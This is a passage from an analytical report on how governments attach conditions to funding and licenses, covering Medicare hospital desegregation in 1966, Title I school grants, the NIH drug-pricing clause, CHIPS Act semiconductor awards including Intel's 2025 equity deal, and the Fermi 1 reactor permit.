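Officials' estimates of compliance rose slowly at first, then very quickly. The January estimate below comes from The Common Reader, a magazine published at Washington University in St. Louis. The April and November estimates come from Anderson and colleagues, and the rest come from Sanford.

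| Date in 1966 | Hospitals in compliance |
|---|---|
| January | At most a third of those in Southern and border states |
| April | 25% of Southern hospitals, with 11% of Southern beds |
| About June 1 | Most Northern hospitals, but fewer than half of Southern ones |
| July 1 | More than 90% nationally and more than 70% in the South |
| November | More than 7,000 certified, while 214 in the South had refused |

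With a month left, leading hospitals in several large cities were still holding out, and they may have expected the government to back down rather than open Medicare without them. Two steps raised p, the chance in the bargaining model that the government would really withhold the money. Officials prepared to take elderly patients to federal hospitals, so that Medicare could start even where local hospitals refused. Johnson also summoned hospital leaders to the White House and told them they had to obey the civil rights law to get Medicare money.

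The July figures need some caution because they count the hospitals that officials accepted as compliant, and those officials badly wanted Medicare to open on time.

### What the inspectors could not see

Staff at some hospitals hid segregationist signs under pictures and posed fake patients to make wards look integrated to inspectors. Sanford says this practice became known as the "HEW shuffle", after the department's initials. In 1973 a representative of the American Public Health Association, describing a study of hospitals in the Mississippi Delta, told Congress that a hospital with warning of a visit could easily move patients around, because their beds had wheels, and appear fully integrated for a day or two. Inspectors in some places also received death threats.

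Enforcement weakened soon after the deadline. The department dismantled the Office of Equal Health Opportunity within months of certifying the 7,000 hospitals. Its successor relied mostly on patients' complaints and made only 300 on-site reviews in 1971.

Even so, Congress's auditors reported in 1972 that the campaign had all but eliminated open discrimination at hospitals in Atlanta, Birmingham, Detroit and Los Angeles, though subtler forms persisted. Private hospitals routinely denied admitting rights to Black physicians, whose patients were mostly Black, so those patients went elsewhere. Five of the 22 private hospitals in Atlanta and Birmingham had admitted a combined 12 Black patients and 442 white ones. The requirement covered how hospitals treated the patients they admitted, but private hospitals could still influence who those patients were.

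Researchers disagree about whether the campaign saved lives. Almond, Chay and Greenstone argued in 2006 that it explained much of a rapid fall in deaths among Black infants in Mississippi. Anderson and colleagues tested this claim with data on 403 counties in five Deep South states, using the date when mothers in each county first had access to a certified hospital. A simple comparison within counties links access to 13.3 fewer deaths per 1,000 Black births, a fall of 28 percent, but the effect disappears when they account for the decline in deaths across the whole region. Their most complete estimate rules out, with 90 percent confidence, a reduction of more than one death per 1,000 births, or about 7 percent of the actual decline between 1965 and 1973.

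Mothers in 335 of the 403 counties already had access to a certified hospital by 1967, so the result depends heavily on the 68 counties that gained access later, and these may have been unusual. The test also measures access to a certified hospital, not equal treatment inside one. But it is a better test than the Mississippi study, whose results became statistically insignificant after the same adjustment. Other influences were also at work, since Black patients' access to care had begun to improve well before Medicare, according to *Population Ecology and the Racial Integration of Hospitals and Nursing Homes*. The safest conclusion is that the condition ended openly separate wards, which inspectors could check, and that there is little evidence it improved infants' health.

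The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) credited the change to the government's decision to require desegregation, verify it and withhold money from hospitals that did not comply. The experience of hospitals that refused at first supports this view. In Jackson, Mississippi, St. Dominic Hospital complied quickly and began receiving Medicare payments in July 1966. Baptist Hospital stayed segregated until April 1969, when its board, under intense financial pressure, voted to start qualifying for Medicare. A government can withhold a construction grant only once, but Medicare pays hospitals continuously, so Baptist lost more Medicare income each year it refused.

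### What Southern school districts did for money

All hospitals faced the threat at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the money. Public schools offer better evidence. The Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965 created Title I, a program of large federal grants for schools with poor pupils. To receive the grants, districts had to meet desegregation targets under the Civil Rights Act. *Paying for Progress* (Cascio, Gordon and colleagues, 2009) examines how 916 districts in ten Southern states responded in the 1966–67 school year.

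The researchers compared equally poor districts in different states. These districts stood to lose different sums, because a district's grant was its number of poor children multiplied by half of its state's average spending per pupil. Comparing districts by grant size alone would have been misleading, because districts with larger grants were poorer and might have behaved differently anyway.

Suppose one state spends $2,000 per pupil and another spends $1,200, so each poor child brings in $1,000 in the first state and $600 in the second. A district where 30 percent of children are poor gets $300 per pupil in the first state, and one where 10 percent are poor gets $100, a gap of $200. In the second state the grants are $180 and $60, a gap of $120. If money matters, the poorer district should desegregate more, relative to the richer one, in the first state than in the second. The design removes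 differences that affect a whole state or all districts of similar poverty. It would mislead only if something else widened the desegregation gap between poor and rich districts in the higher-spending states.

Desegregation itself could also change the grant per pupil by changing enrollment, because some white families left. The researchers therefore isolated the effect of the formula by calculating what each grant would have been with enrollment from 1961 to 1963. Without this correction, the estimates had the same sign but were smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

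The average grant was $277 per pupil in 2007 dollars, about 17 percent of what districts had been spending. Each additional $100 per pupil lowered the chance that a district had made only a token effort, with less than 2 percent of its Black pupils in desegregated schools, by 8.4 percentage points. It raised the chance that a district had between 2 and 6 percent in desegregated schools by 12.9 points, and had no detectable effect above 6 percent. Most districts probably needed to move less than 10 percent of their Black pupils that year to comply, so they seem to have done just enough to receive the grant.

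If every $100 per pupil raised the likelihood of compliance by 8.4 percentage points, moving a typical district from certain tokenism to certain compliance would take about $1,200 per pupil, or 72 percent of average spending in the early 1960s. Cascio and colleagues treat this as the price that white school boards were willing to pay for segregation. Because the figure extrapolates far beyond the average grant, it is better read as a sign of strong resistance than as an exact price. They calculate that the grants explain about 36 percent of the shift away from token desegregation between 1964 and 1966. The rest presumably came from other pressures, including the threat of lawsuits.

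The evidence on teachers is weaker. Another $100 raised the chance that a district had any Black and white teachers in the same school by 6.7 percentage points, but this estimate is just short of statistical significance by the usual tests. Reassuringly, the size of the 1966 grants did not predict significantly more desegregation in 1964, before the program existed.

The government carried out its threat, and by 1966 it had deferred or terminated funds for more than 20 percent of districts. But enforcement was incomplete. In South Carolina, the one state where the researchers could compare each district's change with the guidelines, all the districts that met the criteria got their money on time, but only about 28 percent of those that appeared to fall short had their funds deferred.

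Early money also made court orders less likely. Each additional $100 lowered the chance that a district was under a court order by 6.6 percentage points in 1966, 9 in 1968 and 10 in 1970. By 1972 the effect had halved and was no longer statistically significant. The Nixon administration had stopped withholding funds in 1969, and a 1971 Supreme Court decision had allowed courts to demand more. Districts that had more money at stake in 1966 were no more integrated in later years than other districts, so most of the large changes in Southern schools came through court orders.

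The grants may also have helped the courts indirectly. The department's first guidelines, for 1965, were vague, and in the end it asked districts to transfer only a handful of Black pupils. For 1966 it told districts that had transferred 8 or 9 percent of them to double that share, and districts at 4 or 5 percent to triple it. By 1968 it wanted plans that would leave no school identifiable by race, and the Supreme Court drew on this language in a landmark decision that year. The department could ask for more each year without a new law because districts had to requalify for each year's money. The same flexibility let the next administration stop enforcing the requirement.

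### The pricing clause at NIH

NIH tried to attach a condition to a benefit other than money. Under a 1986 law, federal laboratories can sign cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) with companies. NIH can contribute staff, services and property to the joint research but cannot give the company money. In return for its contribution, the company gets the option to negotiate an exclusive license to any invention that NIH employees make during the project, without competing against other bidders.

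In 1987 Burroughs Wellcome launched AZT, the first drug shown to hinder HIV, at $8,000 to $10,000 per patient per year. Scientists at the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, had helped develop it, and the price caused public anger. In 1989 the Public Health Service, NIH's parent organization, adopted a pricing clause for its model agreements. The clause would not have covered AZT, because the company had neither a CRADA nor an exclusive license from the institute.

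The clause stated the government's "concern" that there be a reasonable relationship between a product's price, the public investment in it and the public's health needs. The government could ask a company with an exclusive license to submit confidential evidence supporting its price. But the model license also protected the company's right to a reasonable profit and denied the government any power to set prices. The model terms included no test for whether a price was reasonable, and no procedure or penalty for one that was not.

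NIH held two public forums on the clause and published reports of both (NIH 1994). At the first forum, in July, several industry panelists said their companies would no longer sign any agreement that included the clause. According to the report, about ten firms were unwilling to sign. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported that Merck was understood to be one of them, and that Pfizer was having the clause removed from an agreement before joining it. According to BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, the panel recommended that NIH drop the clause as a standard feature.

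Consumer advocates objected that the panel was one-sided. James Love, an economist who campaigned for lower drug prices, testified at the second forum, in September, that the first had mainly given companies a platform for their complaints. Knowledge Ecology International, the advocacy group he now directs, has his testimony on its website as *Pricing of Drugs Developed with Public Funds* (1994).

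The September panel included representatives of patients and consumers and came closer to a compromise. Nobody on it defended the clause as written. Industry panelists said their main problem was not knowing how or when the government might intervene in a pricing decision. Consumer panelists asked whether the clause was enforceable and pointed out that the government had never enforced it. Most of the panel wanted NIH at least to define its terms, and there was qualified support for requiring an "accessibility plan" describing how a company would make a drug available to government agencies and needy patients. BioWorld described another possible compromise, in which NIH would use the clause selectively and exempt research on rare diseases.

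NIH chose to remove the clause. Its director, Harold Varmus, announced on April 11, 1995 that the clause had driven companies away from useful collaborations without "an offsetting benefit to the public". He argued that the question of a fair price arises only once a product exists. NIH also explained that no law required or expressly authorized the clause and that pricing was outside its expertise. CRADAs had contributed to six products by then, but none was under an exclusive license, so there was not yet a product to which the clause could apply.

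Specific price terms had some effect, however. *The NIH does not enforce the statutory requirement* (Love, 2023) describes two drugs that NIH developed with Bristol Myers Squibb. For the cancer drug Taxol, NIH and the company agreed on a formula that tied the price to those of 15 other products. The formula allowed the company to charge $4.87 a milligram, although NIH had been paying a contractor $0.25 a milligram to make the drug for trials. For the HIV drug ddI, the company agreed to a price about 30 percent below that of AZT. Love attributes both prices to the pricing clause, but NIH signed the ddI license in January 1988, before the 1989 policy. The ddI price is therefore better evidence for negotiating a specific price than for a general clause.

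### Did companies stay away?

The number of agreements seems to support Varmus. NIH signed 32 CRADAs in fiscal 1995, the last year of the clause, then 87 in 1996 and 153 in 1997. Opponents of price conditions still cite the increase as evidence that the clause had kept companies out.

In *The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH*, Love (2021) shows that most of it came from a change in the paperwork. In 1996 NIH introduced a new kind of agreement, the materials CRADA, which resembled the existing agreements for transferring research materials, and the larger totals include it. His annual figures give these totals for the five years on either side of the repeal:

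| Fiscal years | Standard CRADAs | Materials CRADAs | Total | NIH appropriations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1995 | 160 | None | 160 | $49.8 billion |
| 1996–2000 | 201 | 423 | 624 | $71.8 billion |

The total number of agreements almost quadrupled, but standard agreements rose by only about a quarter, while NIH's budget grew by 44 percent. NIH signed about 2.8 standard agreements per billion dollars of its budget after the repeal, down from 3.2 before it. The budget is an imperfect measure because most of it goes to outside researchers, while CRADAs involve NIH's own laboratories. Still, the comparison does not support the idea of a sudden recovery.

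Before the repeal, NIH's own administrators had similarly said that the number of new agreements had not declined since 1990, according to the report on the September 1994 forum. There were 32, 26, 30 and 41 new agreements in fiscal years 1990 to 1993, respectively.

The earlier years are harder to interpret. The number of agreements roughly doubled each year, from 10 in 1987 to 20 in 1988 and 42 in 1989, then stopped growing just after the clause appeared. The clause may have caused this, or the new program may have already signed agreements with its most obvious partners. If the clause alone had been responsible, growth should have resumed after 1995, but the number fell to 22 in 2006, lower than in any year when the clause applied, and did not rise well above its old range until the following decade. Love concludes that other factors drove the numbers.

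Love's counts leave out collaborations that companies never proposed, and they weight a major drug project the same as a minor study. Companies may also have become less willing to share compounds with NIH scientists outside formal CRADAs, as some of those scientists reported. If so, some of the 423 materials agreements could represent exchanges that the clause had discouraged. Love regards the new form as a rebranding of existing transfer agreements, but testing this would require the number of transfer agreements before 1996, which his data do not include. Most likely, the clause deterred some companies but had a modest effect on the number of agreements, and the public gave up little enforceable protection when NIH withdrew it.

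### Why refusal mattered more to NIH

Both the hospital rule and the pricing clause were in place before recipients received anything, so timing can't explain why only the hospital rule lasted. One reason is that hospitals had more to lose by refusing. A hospital that refused Medicare risked a quarter or more of its income every year, and no other customer could easily replace the government. A drug company that refused a CRADA lost access to some NIH scientists and a possible license, but it could still do the research itself or with a university. Companies regularly made such agreements with universities, according to the 1994 report.

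A federal condition loses force when someone else is willing to replace the money, and this affected the schools too. In Alabama, Governor George Wallace offered special state funds to districts that defied the Civil Rights Act, to make up for the federal money they lost. Cascio and colleagues found very similar results when they left Alabama out, so his offer does not explain their findings.

The hospital rule was also much clearer. An administrator could quickly work out what it meant to assign beds without regard to race, and an inspector could check by walking through the wards. A company that signed a CRADA could not know what price the government would consider reasonable ten years later, so it was being asked to invest before it knew the requirement. This is the hold-up problem described by Klein and colleagues, even though the clause was in the agreement from the start. A requirement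 that officials will define later has many of the disadvantages of a condition added late, including the fear it causes among investors.

Later contracts suggest that drug companies can accept a price condition if the benefit is large and the condition is clearly defined. During the Covid-19 pandemic the US government signed contracts to develop and buy treatments, vaccines and tests, and Love lists more than a dozen with price terms. Pfizer, which had wanted the price clause out of its CRADA in 1994, accepted a price condition in its November 2021 contract for the antiviral drug Paxlovid. If any of seven other wealthy countries agreed to buy the same amount or less at a lower price, Pfizer had to notify the US government within 30 days, and the government could choose to pay the lower price. Sanofi, Novavax and Eli Lilly accepted comparable limits. The emergency made these contracts unusual,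 and the companies were selling a product to a very large buyer, but the contracts still show that companies' refusal in the 1990s was not a fixed objection to every price condition.

The two conditions also had different legal foundations. Title VI was an act of Congress, so an administration could neglect it but not repeal it. The pricing clause was a policy in a model agreement, and NIH removed it with an announcement. According to Love, NIH also gave up enforcing it in agreements that companies had already signed.

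The department could work around refusals more easily than NIH could. About three Southern hospitals refused for every 100 that officials certified nationwide, and the department had planned for patients who would need treatment elsewhere. NIH had no substitute for companies that owned the compounds its scientists wanted to study. One investigator told the 1994 panel that a potential partner had already synthesized several promising epilepsy compounds but would not provide them without broad rights to whatever NIH might discover. The panel was not certain that the pricing clause was to blame, but the case shows how much NIH depended on the companies it was trying to bind.

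## Payment in stages: the US semiconductor subsidies

Few companies can build the most advanced chip factories, so the US Department of Commerce depended on the companies it subsidized much as NIH had depended on drug companies. Its one advantage was a large sum that it could pay out slowly. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, a company builds with its own or borrowed money and collects its grant in installments as it reaches milestones, so Commerce still has money to withhold years after it signs an award. Commerce gave up that advantage with Intel in August 2025, when it released the company from its remaining milestones and paid out the rest of its award in a single day in exchange for shares.

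### From the statute to the signed award

Congress created the subsidy program in a defense law for fiscal year 2021. The CHIPS Act then provided $39 billion for factories and equipment and $11 billion for research. *Semiconductors* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, describes what happened next. The Commerce Department issued a call for applications in February 2023 and another that September for smaller materials and equipment projects. Under the first call, officials offered selected applicants nonbinding preliminary terms, investigated further and then negotiated the award. They signed the first award in September 2024. By July 2025 they had committed $30.9 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans to 19 companies for 40 projects.

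In March 2024 Commerce offered Intel preliminary terms of up to $8.5 billion in grants and the option of up to $11 billion in loans, subject to due diligence and further negotiation, according to I-Connect007's *Intel, Biden Admin Announce up to $8.5 Billion in Direct Funding*. The award Intel signed in November was $7.865 billion, with no loan. Data Center Dynamics' *US government awards reduced CHIPS Act funding for Intel* cites a New York Times report that attributed the cut partly to a separate $3.5 billion contract for Intel to make chips for the military and intelligence agencies.

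The conditions came from different places, and some were much firmer than others.

| Condition | Who set it | How firmly it bound recipients |
|---|---|---|
| No major expansion of chipmaking in "countries of concern", which include China, for ten years | Congress | Binding; Commerce can reclaim the grant |
| No joint research or technology licensing with certain foreign entities | Congress | Binding; Commerce can reclaim the grant |
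| No award money for dividends or share buybacks | Congress | Binding, but only on the award money |
| Commitments to invest in workers and the community | Congress | Binding, though applicants proposed much of the detail |
| Sharing of unexpectedly high profits | Commerce, in the first call | Required for grants above $150 million, with limited exceptions |
| Childcare for workers | Commerce, in the first call | Plan required from applicants seeking more than $150 million in grants; childcare itself binding where Commerce wrote it into an award |

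The buyback rule is weaker than it sounds, because a company that receives $1 billion for a factory can spend all of it on the factory and use the $1 billion of its own money that this frees up to buy back shares.

Under the first call for applications, any company seeking more than $150 million in grants had to submit a plan for giving its factory and construction workers access to childcare. Officials considered childcare and parental leave when they judged an applicant's workforce plans, one of six criteria. They gave the most weight to economic and national security, so a company with a weak childcare plan could still have won a grant. Some awards also required the recipient to provide childcare.

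Commerce used profit sharing to discourage companies from understating their expected profits. Officials set each grant at roughly the amount needed to make the project profitable enough for the company to invest, so a company could get a larger grant by forecasting lower profits. Commerce negotiated agreements covering 27 of the 40 projects, under which companies would hand over part of any profit above a threshold. The median threshold was $7.7 billion and the median share was 22 percent. On those terms, a project that earned $9.7 billion would owe $440 million, or 22 percent of the extra $2 billion. Commerce set the thresholds well above projected profits and generally did not expect to collect anything, so a company that had forecast honestly gave up little by agreeing.

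Commerce's bargaining power was limited even before it signed an award. The median award covered only 14.2 percent of a project's expected capital costs. Companies could also claim a federal tax credit worth 25 percent of qualifying investment, which Congress later raised to 35 percent, without negotiating an award. A chipmaker that found Commerce's demands too expensive could turn down the grant and still receive the larger subsidy.

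### Three dates and a clawback

The awards use three kinds of date. The anticipated date is when the company expects to finish a milestone, and there is no penalty for missing it. If the company finishes a milestone after its due date, it cannot collect the money for that milestone. If it has not finished the whole project by the clawback date, Commerce can demand the return of money it has already paid.

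Suppose a company expects to install its equipment by June 2027, but the installation isn't due until June 2028. The clawback date for the factory is December 2030. If the company installs the equipment in March 2028, it is nine months later than expected but still gets paid. If it takes until August 2028, it loses that installment but can still collect later ones. If the factory is unfinished at the end of 2030, the company could also have to repay earlier installments.

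Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement*, signed in November 2024, let Commerce recover money on a sliding scale, depending on how late the project was, how much it was already producing and whether an industry downturn had caused the delay. Commerce could take back everything it had paid for a project if Intel was likely to finish more than a year after the clawback date, but no more than 20 percent if Intel was likely to finish within a year. For the $1.5 billion grant for Intel's Ohio factory, 20 percent would be at most $300 million.

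Officials are more likely to enforce the smaller penalty than to demand the whole grant. Commerce could also refuse Intel's future applications for CHIPS money. But the company's total liability under the agreement could not exceed what it had received, except in cases such as fraud.

Withholding money was also quicker than recovering it. If Intel disputed a breach, most of Commerce's remedies had to wait for a resolution process that could last 180 days. Commerce could still suspend payments during that time if the breach affected the whole company rather than a single project.

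Before each payment, Intel had to show that it had reached the milestone, obtained the necessary permits, complied with the program's requirements and had no unresolved default. Commerce could therefore check every condition at each payment, but a payment did not entitle it to add new ones. Both parties had to sign any amendment, and Commerce could impose extra conditions by itself only after a default, while Intel corrected the problem.

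Some of the money rewarded work already finished. Intel qualified for at least $1 billion before the end of 2024 for milestones it had reached before signing, according to Bend Bulletin's *Intel gets $7.9 billion chips award for US factory expansion* (2024). Such a payment can't speed up construction, but it does bring the recipient under the restrictions on expansion abroad.

### What Commerce had paid and changed by April 2026

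By April 2026 Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion, about 42 percent of the $31.2 billion in grants it had awarded, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). Intel had received $7.865 billion of the amount paid. The other companies had received about $5.2 billion, or 22 percent, of the $23.3 billion awarded to them, and Commerce still held the rest.

Eleven companies had been paid for completing 24 milestones. They had met every due date, but only about half of the anticipated dates. Another 125 milestones were in progress. Nine had passed their anticipated dates, but none had reached its due date. Commerce had therefore not yet had to refuse a payment for lateness, and it is unclear whether it would.

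Commerce still changed most companies' awards, negotiating amendments with 14 recipients between January 2025 and April 2026. Nine of these amendments changed workforce terms, which included removing childcare requirements, giving companies more freedom to move money between activities and clarifying when they had to report progress. GAO does not say how many of the nine companies lost the childcare requirement. Commerce also dropped profit sharing for two projects and revised it for a third, a count that apparently leaves out Intel.

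Two other companies changed their schedules. One pushed back all three kinds of date on two projects, which it now expects to finish two years later than it first agreed. It told GAO that it did this to add a project elsewhere that could start operating sooner. The other added a milestone and moved some anticipated dates, but kept its due dates and clawback date. The first company's change matters more to the government's bargaining power, because moving the due date and the clawback date delays any penalty for lateness. It may still have been a good trade if the new factory opens early.

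The Trump administration also wanted shares in the companies, which the original awards had not included. It could make this a condition of new awards. USA Rare Earth, which is building a mine and magnet factories, gave Commerce equity valued at $277 million for a grant of the same amount, and warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) valued at about $302 million for a $1.3 billion loan. Companies that already had awards could refuse, but two, including Intel, agreed to amendments involving equity.

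### Intel trades its milestones for shares

By August 2025, the Commerce Department had paid Intel about $2.2 billion. The remaining $5.695 billion, 72 percent of the award, depended on milestones at factories in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. Intel had lost $2.9 billion in the second quarter, and *U.S. Is Taking 10 Percent Intel Stake in Equity for Grants Deal* (2025), from the news digest ETCentric, questioned whether the company could keep meeting the terms.

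The two sides signed a new agreement on August 22, and Intel disclosed the terms to investors in its *Form 8-K* (2025) of that date. Commerce would pay the $5.695 billion early. It would also pay $3.175 billion under Secure Enclave, the military chip program, as Intel met that program's separate conditions. In return, Intel would issue up to 433.3 million shares, about 9.9 percent of the company, at an average price of about $20.47. It put 158.7 million of them in escrow until the Secure Enclave money arrived.

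Five days later, Intel's *Implementing Amendment to Direct Funding Agreement* (2025) changed the completion requirement for the company's six projects. All six would count as complete once Intel had spent the full amount of its award, $7.865 billion, on eligible costs. GAO reports that Commerce considered them complete on the day of the amendment because it found that Intel had already spent that much.

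Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 27 supports this account. Intel certified that it had spent at least $7.865 billion and received the $5.695 billion that day. But the test was much easier than the one it replaced. The amendment moved the date from which spending counted from February 6, 2024 back to February 28, 2023, adding almost a year of earlier costs. Intel did not say how much of the total came from that year, so the filing doesn't show whether it would have passed under the old date. The amendment also combined spending on all the projects, so spending in Arizona could make up for a shortfall in Ohio. The new test required Intel to spend about 8 percent of the roughly $100 billion it had planned to invest in the four states, an amount no larger than the government was giving it.

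The signed amendment kept several of the clawback terms on money already paid, though some no longer have much effect. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, had reported when the deal was announced that officials would remove the terms.

| Subject | Award of November 2024 | After August 27, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones | Intel collects after reaching each one | Removed; Commerce pays the balance at once |
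| Late completion | Commerce can recover up to the whole grant for a project | Clause remains, but every project counts as complete |
| Abandoning a factory, or using it for something else | Commerce can recover all or part of the grant | Removed |
| Profit sharing | Applies in Arizona, New Mexico and Ohio | Removed |
| Worker and community commitments | Run until five years after completion | Run only until completion |
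| Expanding in countries of concern | Commerce can act on breaches for ten years | Unchanged |
| Award money for buybacks or dividends | Barred | Unchanged |

On a literal reading, the worker and community commitments had already expired when Commerce made the payment, because Intel's projects were complete by then. The late-completion clawback could matter only if Intel's certification proved false. Under the original award, changing a clawback date would have triggered a statutory procedure that includes notifying Congress. The amendment kept those dates and redefined completion.

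Congress imposed the restrictions that stayed in force, and Commerce could not bargain them away. Commerce had set the profit-sharing terms and the milestone schedule itself. The same difference separates Title VI, which Congress enacted, from the pricing clause that the NIH wrote into its own agreements.

### Was it a good trade?

Intel presented the agreement as a sign of the administration's confidence in the company. The strongest argument for the agreement is that the government received shares for $8.9 billion it had already promised to pay as grants, and by July 15, 2026 those shares, including the ones in escrow, were worth about $44.6 billion. Nobody could have counted on this fivefold rise, and the value could just as easily have fallen. But under the original terms the government would at best have received a share of unexpectedly high profits, and Commerce had never planned on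 receiving one.

Intel's weakness is also an argument against withholding the money. Reimbursement works well for a company that can pay for construction itself. A company that runs short of cash misses its milestones, and the government then withholds money when the project most needs it. Withholding the $5.7 billion would have protected taxpayers without getting the factories built.

The deal also strengthened the condition that Intel keep control of its foundry business, which makes chips for Intel and other companies. The original award had let Commerce reclaim its grants if Intel gave up control, with some exceptions. The deal added warrants for Commerce to buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each, which it can exercise only if Intel's stake in the foundry business falls below 51 percent within five years. At the July 2026 share price of $102.99, the warrants would be worth roughly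 $20 billion to the government, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. That is a much larger penalty than returning a $7.865 billion grant.

The government lost its hold over construction. Congress had funded the program to get factories built in the United States, and Intel's share price can rise whether or not it finishes them. The amendment lets Intel move the entire $1.5 billion for Ohio to its other projects, as long as no project has more than $3 billion in total. Intel no longer has to report progress on the old milestones, so Commerce has also lost a routine way to learn if construction slows.

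The government's shares in Intel do not make up for this. A public stake can work as a soft-coded condition, but Commerce took no board seat and must vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can vote freely on proposals that would damage Intel's relationship with the government or breach the agreement, but these exceptions do more to protect the agreement than to ensure that the factories are built.

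Intel warned investors that the courts, Congress or a later administration could find the transaction unauthorized or void. It also said that the new shares diluted existing holdings, and that a large government stake could expose it to extra regulation abroad, where it made 76 percent of its sales. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the warning is little evidence of how likely a challenge is, but it does mean that even the equity stake is legally uncertain.

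Intel could have received the $5.695 billion without giving up any shares if it had reached its milestones. It may have agreed to give up shares because it doubted that it could reach them, or because it feared that Commerce would not pay even if it did. The treatment of research awards at the same time suggests that the second worry was reasonable.

### The research awards

Commerce canceled about $7.8 billion in awards from the $11 billion that Congress had provided for semiconductor research. Of that, $7.4 billion was for Natcast, a nonprofit that Commerce chose to run a new National Semiconductor Technology Center. By early 2025 Natcast had signed up 200 companies and universities as members and was preparing research facilities. In August 2025 Commerce declared its agreement with Natcast void. Natcast laid off all its employees and closed the next month.

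The government's reason was that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had concluded that Commerce set up Natcast to act as a federal agency without specific permission from Congress, which the law forbids. The office had earlier told Commerce that the arrangement was lawful, but said it had since found errors in its reasoning. Commerce officials also told GAO they had changed the research programs to match the current administration's priorities.

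They gave only the second reason for ending a $285 million award to the Semiconductor Research Corporation, a nonprofit that ran an institute developing digital models of chip production. Commerce terminated the award for convenience in December 2025. The institute closed two months later, and the nonprofit laid off more than two-thirds of its staff.

Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid to Natcast, but $64.1 million had already been spent on closing costs such as leases. GAO also found that at least two years of planning were lost. Its main criticism is that Commerce dismantled the programs before it had a plan for replacing them. The law still requires a national center and a program for chip packaging, the work of connecting and enclosing finished chips. Commerce has since put $900 million into three companies in return for equity and made preliminary awards of about $2 billion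 for quantum computing. GAO found no public information explaining how these investments and awards fit the programs Congress had ordered. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to write detailed plans and timelines.

The packaging program bears most directly on payment in stages. In January 2025 Commerce awarded three recipients $100 million each. It paid one recipient about $11.3 million for milestones completed through April 2025, but nothing for those completed from May 2025 until the recipient stopped work in February 2026. Commerce terminated another award before paying anything, and the third recipient has also received nothing.

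This is hold-up by the government. Under staged payment, a company spends first and trusts that the money will follow. A company that has watched Commerce leave completed milestones unpaid for ten months has good reason to demand more of its next grant at signing, which would leave the government less to withhold later.

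## Building first and proving safety later: reactors and spacecraft

The CHIPS awards tied payment to steps that an official could confirm, such as installing equipment in a factory. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) faced a harder problem in 1956, when a company wanted to build a new kind of reactor near Detroit and nobody yet knew whether it would be safe to run. The AEC let construction begin and postponed its full safety finding until the company had finished the plant.

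Postponing the proof of safety looks like an answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because officials can learn more before they judge. It also seems to preserve their bargaining power. In the factory model, the money a government could withhold shrank with each payment, but a company that needs a license to operate has more to lose with every dollar it spends. Whether postponement works then depends on p, the chance that officials would refuse to license a finished plant.

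### A reactor near Detroit

The AEC both regulated and promoted civilian nuclear power. In August 1955 it accepted a proposal from the utility Detroit Edison into a program that encouraged private companies to build demonstration plants with AEC research support. Walker Cisler, the utility's president, formed the Power Reactor Development Company to build and own the plant, later known as Fermi 1.

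The reactor was a fast breeder, which would produce about 1.2 times as much nuclear fuel as it consumed. Liquid sodium, which can burn or explode in contact with air or water, would carry away the heat. The reactor's closest American predecessor, a test reactor in Idaho, produced 1.7 megawatts of electricity, compared with the 100 megawatts planned for Detroit. In November 1955, part of the Idaho reactor's core melted during an experiment.

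An outside panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed the company's plans in June 1956. According to *Insuring Against Catastrophe*, an official history, the committee found "insufficient information available at this time" to show that the reactor could run at the site without endangering the public. It also doubted that experiments could supply the information before the company planned to apply for an operating license, unless the AEC expanded its own research.

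Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor who led the committee's work on fast reactors, was more optimistic than most of his colleagues. He expected experiments to answer the questions the committee had already thought of, but he worried that a new technology always produces "serious surprises which were not anticipated by the designers", and that a seemingly trivial detail could affect safety. A prototype would expose such surprises, and some members wanted one at a remote site whatever the experiments showed. The AEC was planning a larger test reactor in Idaho, but it would start too late to serve as a prototype.

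As with the Dutch railways, the real commitment to the project seems to have come before the formal one. Cisler had chosen August 8 for the groundbreaking more than a month before the committee met, and he sent invitations in mid-June. On June 28 the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he intended to go, although his agency had not yet decided whether to allow construction.

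The commissioners voted three to one for the permit on August 1. Harold Vance, who voted in favor, acknowledged that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit until it was satisfied about safety, but argued that waiting could delay an important program and that the chances of solving the problems were very good. Thomas Murray voted against. He had already angered his colleagues, who wanted the committee's letter kept confidential, by reading its conclusions aloud to the House subcommittee. John Dingell, a Michigan congressman, urged the government to withhold any federal funds for the plant until the company had resolved every safety problem. The AEC chose a weaker condition, requiring the company to submit a final hazards report before the reactor could operate, showing "reasonable assurance" that operation would not endanger the public.

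### The argument in court

Three labor unions with members in the area challenged the permit. The AEC held hearings in 1957 and reaffirmed its decision in 1959, so the unions appealed to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. In *International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers v. United States* (1960), a divided court set the AEC's order aside. The judges noted that about two million people lived within 30 miles of the site and the company expected to spend $44 million on research, construction and testing. Once a company has invested so much, they wrote, the pressure to let it operate "will be great and may be irresistible".

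The company and the government appealed. In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, held that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure. To issue a construction permit, the AEC needed enough information to be reasonably assured that a reactor of this general type could run safely at the site. It could leave its definitive finding about the actual reactor until the company applied to operate it. Brennan thought the AEC had good reason to separate the two findings because reactor designs were changing quickly and engineers might solve a problem during construction.

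Brennan then turned to the unions' fear that the AEC could not ignore the company's investment. The AEC and the company both conceded that the law forbade the agency to consider it. The company, he wrote, "proceeds with construction at its own risk", and might never receive a license. It still had to pass a public review by the advisory committee and a hearing at which the unions could object, and a court could review the result. Even then, the AEC would raise the permitted power in steps, with a public hearing at each one.

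In 1954 nuclear industry witnesses, including one from the Detroit project's predecessor, complained to Congress that a company could invest large sums and then be denied permission to operate. They said this was unfair and would discourage investment, a familiar fear of hold-up. Congress left the provision unchanged.

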